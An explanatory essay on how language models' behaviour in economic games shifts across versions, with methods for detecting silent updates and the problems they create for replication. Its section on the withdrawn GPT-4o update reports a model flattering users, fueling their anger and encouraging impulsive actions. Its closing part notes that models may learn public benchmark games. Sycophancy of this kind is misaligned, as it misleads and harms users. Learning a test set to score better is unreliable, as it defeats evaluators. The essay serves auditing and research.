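Scores in individual games changed considerably. In the diner's dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill and each member orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish isn't worth its full price, but it is worth the tenth of it that each diner pays, so everyone is tempted to order it and ends up paying too much. GPT-3.5's score in this game was 67.0 in June, 1.4 in November and 2.8 in January. In a public goods game, its score went from 17.7 to 43.5 and then 38.9.

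These scores are not cooperation rates, because Huang and colleagues note that spontaneous cooperation lowers a model's score in games of this type. If that holds for both games, the November version was much more cooperative than its predecessor in the restaurant-bill game and less cooperative in the common-pot game.

The first update to GPT-3.5 also changed its scores much more than the second. Five of the eight scores changed by more than 15 points between June and November, but none changed by more than about 7 between November and January. A user who had seen only the second update would have thought the model quite stable.

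### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The model identifiers in the GPT-3.5 studies included dates, so users could tell that the versions might differ. But when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model too eager to please.

OpenAI reported on May 2, 2025 that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It attributed this to several changes in training that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

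OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether a model was ready, and it released the update.

The update wasn't strictly silent, because OpenAI had announced that it was improving GPT-4o's personality. But users could not have guessed from the announcement that the model would become so agreeable. The case also fits poorly with the view that a developer's training gives its models a lasting disposition, because OpenAI markedly changed the character of the same model and then reversed the change within days.

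Sycophancy toward a user is different from cooperation with another player, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover games. The more agreeable GPT-4o might have conceded more in a negotiation, or it might have bargained harder to please the user it represented. None of the game experiments described so far has detected a silent update changing how a model plays. A researcher would have to run the same games under the same model name on at least two dates, but researchers usually test each model once and publish.

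### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can't inspect the weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, but can compare what comes out of the service at different times. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could come from the same source. Their version works like this:

1. Send the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, and save all the answers.
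2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the first set, for pairs within the second set, and for pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, repeating the calculation each time, to see how large a result chance alone would produce.

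Suppose pairs within the first set match at 12 positions on average, and pairs within the second match at 14. If pairs across the sets match at 13, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 13 = 0, which shows no sign of a difference. If they match at only 10, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. Whether 6 is large enough to matter depends on the shuffled results.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would detect a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the weights less precisely to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The smallest reduction in precision was much harder to detect.

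Further training detectably changed a model's output even on unrelated text. The researchers trained a Llama model (an open model from Meta) on examples of computer code, then tested it by having it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the extra data, the test detected the change more than half the time. An update that made a model more flattering or less cooperative would therefore probably also be detectable in ordinary prose.

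For a closed model, the trusted copy has to be the service's own earlier output, so the test works only if somebody saved enough answers before the change. Many services also return plain text instead of tokens, so the test has to compare characters. This makes subtle changes harder to find, but the test still detected nearly every case where one model had replaced another. The exception was closely related Llama models, where it detected about 75% of replacements.

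The same calculation gives a rough distance between any two models. Models from the same family generally wrote more similar text than models of the same size from different families. Two generations of Llama were close together, but some generations of GPT were not. So in writing style too, the similarity between models in a family can vary by company.

Newer methods can be more sensitive but require more from the tester. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what an AI service runs, describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. The tester then ranks the service's answer among the others by likelihood. If both come from the same model, high and low ranks should be equally common. The tester needs the model's weights, so the test can't be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

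These tests can show that a service's output has changed, but not whether the model cooperates less. A new hidden instruction or a harmless change in formatting would also trigger them. Researchers can best use them as an inexpensive way to decide when to run the games again.

### How many games a check needs

Suppose a model used to cooperate in 55% of its decisions and an update lowers the rate to 45%. If we test only 50 decisions before and after, we could easily miss the change or mistake chance for a change. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions needed on each date is:

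n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 55% to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 decisions per date.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller changes take many more decisions to detect. Detecting a fall half as large, from 52.5% to 47.5%, takes about 1,560 decisions per date. The fall from 50.3% to 6.3% that Affonso found between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini would be detectable with about 13 decisions per version, while confirming that Claude Sonnet's rise from 69.0% to 70.9% is real would take about 9,100.

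The rounds of one game are not independent, so 39 ten-round games don't provide 390 independent decisions. A standard correction multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of rounds and r is the correlation between decisions in the same game. If r is 0.3, the multiplier for ten rounds is 3.7, and the experimenter needs about 1,440 decisions, or 144 games. If a model makes the same choice throughout each game, each game counts as one observation and the experimenter needs 390 games.

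Testing only the first round takes fewer requests than playing complete games. The model makes its first choice before its opponent has moved, so an experimenter can announce a ten-round game, record that choice and stop. Each request then gives one independent decision, as long as the temperature is high enough for the answers to vary. But this method would have missed the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which both cooperated in the first round of every game and differed only in the last round, so a proper check has to include some complete games.

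Regular checks also produce false alarms. If a company tests its agent every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it should expect two or three a year even if the model never changes. Lowering the risk to 1% reduces this to about one every two years, but raises the number of decisions needed in the 55-to-45 example from 390 to about 580.

None of this is very expensive. Affonso paid about 15 cents per game for Claude Opus 4.6, so 390 complete games would cost about $59 at that rate. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar on each of their text audits. The main obstacle is that someone has to collect the first sample before there is any reason to suspect a change.

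### Three ways a replication can fail

When psychologists repeat an experiment and get a different result, they usually ask whether the original finding was wrong. With language models, the original finding may be correct but impossible to check.

The simplest reason an experiment can't be repeated is that the developer has retired the model snapshot it used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has been retired, which affects the comparison between generations of Claude. Zúñiga Bolívar chose not to rerun that model alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6, and he doesn't mention whether it was still available.

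Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably no longer available from Anthropic when the new study was run. The company had scheduled the model's retirement for October 2025, and the study includes models from 2026. Cloud services may have kept it for longer.

When random errors disturbed the players' moves, cooperative takeovers fell by an average of 6 percentage points for the new Claude and 13 for the old one. The new model looks more robust, but the 7-point difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that only a matched rerun of the old model could show whether the improvement is real. No one can do that rerun if no service still offers the old model.

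A moved alias is harder to detect, because the experiment still runs and the records show the same name for both models. Anyone who used Google's `gemini-flash-latest` before and after its move in May 2026 would have had this problem. If someone had run the diner's dilemma under a general name that moved from the June to the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, the score would have dropped from 67 to 1 for no visible reason.

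Papers can also cause confusion about which model was tested without using an alias. Polachek and colleagues misnamed two models in their paper, so anyone who relied on those names to replicate the work would have tested the wrong models. Readers can correct the mistake only because the appendix gives the model identifiers.

In other cases, researchers know exactly which model they are using, but its successor behaves differently under the same protocol. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment on the size of the stakes, Gemini 1.5 Pro, like people, offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers stayed close to 35% from 200 rupees upward. Researchers who tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro might have concluded that Google's models respond to stakes as people do.

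Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that presented the same games in four social settings: a meeting between chief executives, an environmental conference, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4 mostly followed the structure of the game, and in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated in the chat between friends and defected in the other three settings. The GPT-3.5 result may be accurate and still not predict how GPT-4 plays.

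When a result doesn't repeat on a new snapshot, the model may have changed or the original result may have been unreliable. To find out which, a researcher has to test the old snapshot again alongside the new one. If the old snapshot still behaves as reported, the new one differs. If it doesn't, the first result may have been a fluke, or the software around the model may have changed. Once the old snapshot is gone, researchers can no longer tell whether the model changed or the first study was wrong.

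### What researchers and developers can do

Recording exact model identifiers is easy and prevents most confusion about aliases. Researchers should also record the date, reasoning effort and temperature, since a default can change while the identifier stays the same. Zúñiga Bolívar lists exact versions in his published code, and Phelps and Russell list theirs in their paper. But once a model is retired, later researchers can't test it even if they know its exact identifier.

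Archived outputs remain available after a model changes. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the answers from both dates, so anyone can still examine what GPT-4 wrote about prime numbers in March 2023. Such archives can also serve as the first sample in a two-sample test if they contain several answers to each prompt. Many benchmarks keep only one answer per prompt, so researchers can't tell how much the answers varied before the change.

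An archive's usefulness depends on the experiment's design. A record of moves shows only what a model did against the opponents it met. Zúñiga Bolívar has permanently archived the strategy programs from his experiment, which will play the same way even after the models are no longer available. Ten years from now, a researcher could enter the strategies of today's Claude in a tournament against opponents that don't exist yet.

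Even so, the archive preserves only what the model wrote. Nobody can use it to get another 25 strategies from a retired model, or to find out whether a different prompt would have made the strategies less aggressive.

Open weights solve the problem of retirement more completely, because anyone who has downloaded a Llama model can run the same weights indefinitely. But an open model used through somebody else's service may differ from the published one. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 produced text that differed detectably from that of Meta's published weights. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output.

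Running the weights yourself avoids this, but the largest models need more hardware than most researchers have, and findings about Llama don't necessarily apply to Claude or GPT. Open models are more useful for studying how dispositions change between versions in general. Researchers could run several generations from one company on the same machine and measure the changes without worrying that the evidence will disappear.

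Developers of closed models could help replication most by keeping old versions. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes later replication possible in principle, but outsiders still can't use a retired model unless Anthropic runs it for them. As a next step, developers could accept a fixed set of test prompts from researchers and return a retired model's answers, which would take far less computing power than keeping every old model available to the public.

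Running a fixed set of tests regularly would deal with the shortage of first samples. A university or public institute could run the same games on every major model on its release day, then repeat them monthly on whatever model is offered under that name. Zúñiga Bolívar designed his 48 conditions so that others can add new models, which would turn a single comparison into a continuing record. The tests should also include an open model run on the institute's own computers. If that model's results changed, the cause would have to be the testing software, because the model's weights could not have changed.

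Models may learn a permanent test. Huang and colleagues warn that standard versions of well-known games may already be in the training data, and they designed GAMA-Bench so that researchers can vary the number of players, the payoffs and other settings. But if the games changed from year to year, a difference in the results could come from the games rather than the models. An institute could keep two fixed sets of games, one public and one secret. If a new release cooperated more in the public games but not in the secret ones, it would probably have learned the public set. The secrecy would not be perfect, because every run sends the prompts to the developer being tested.
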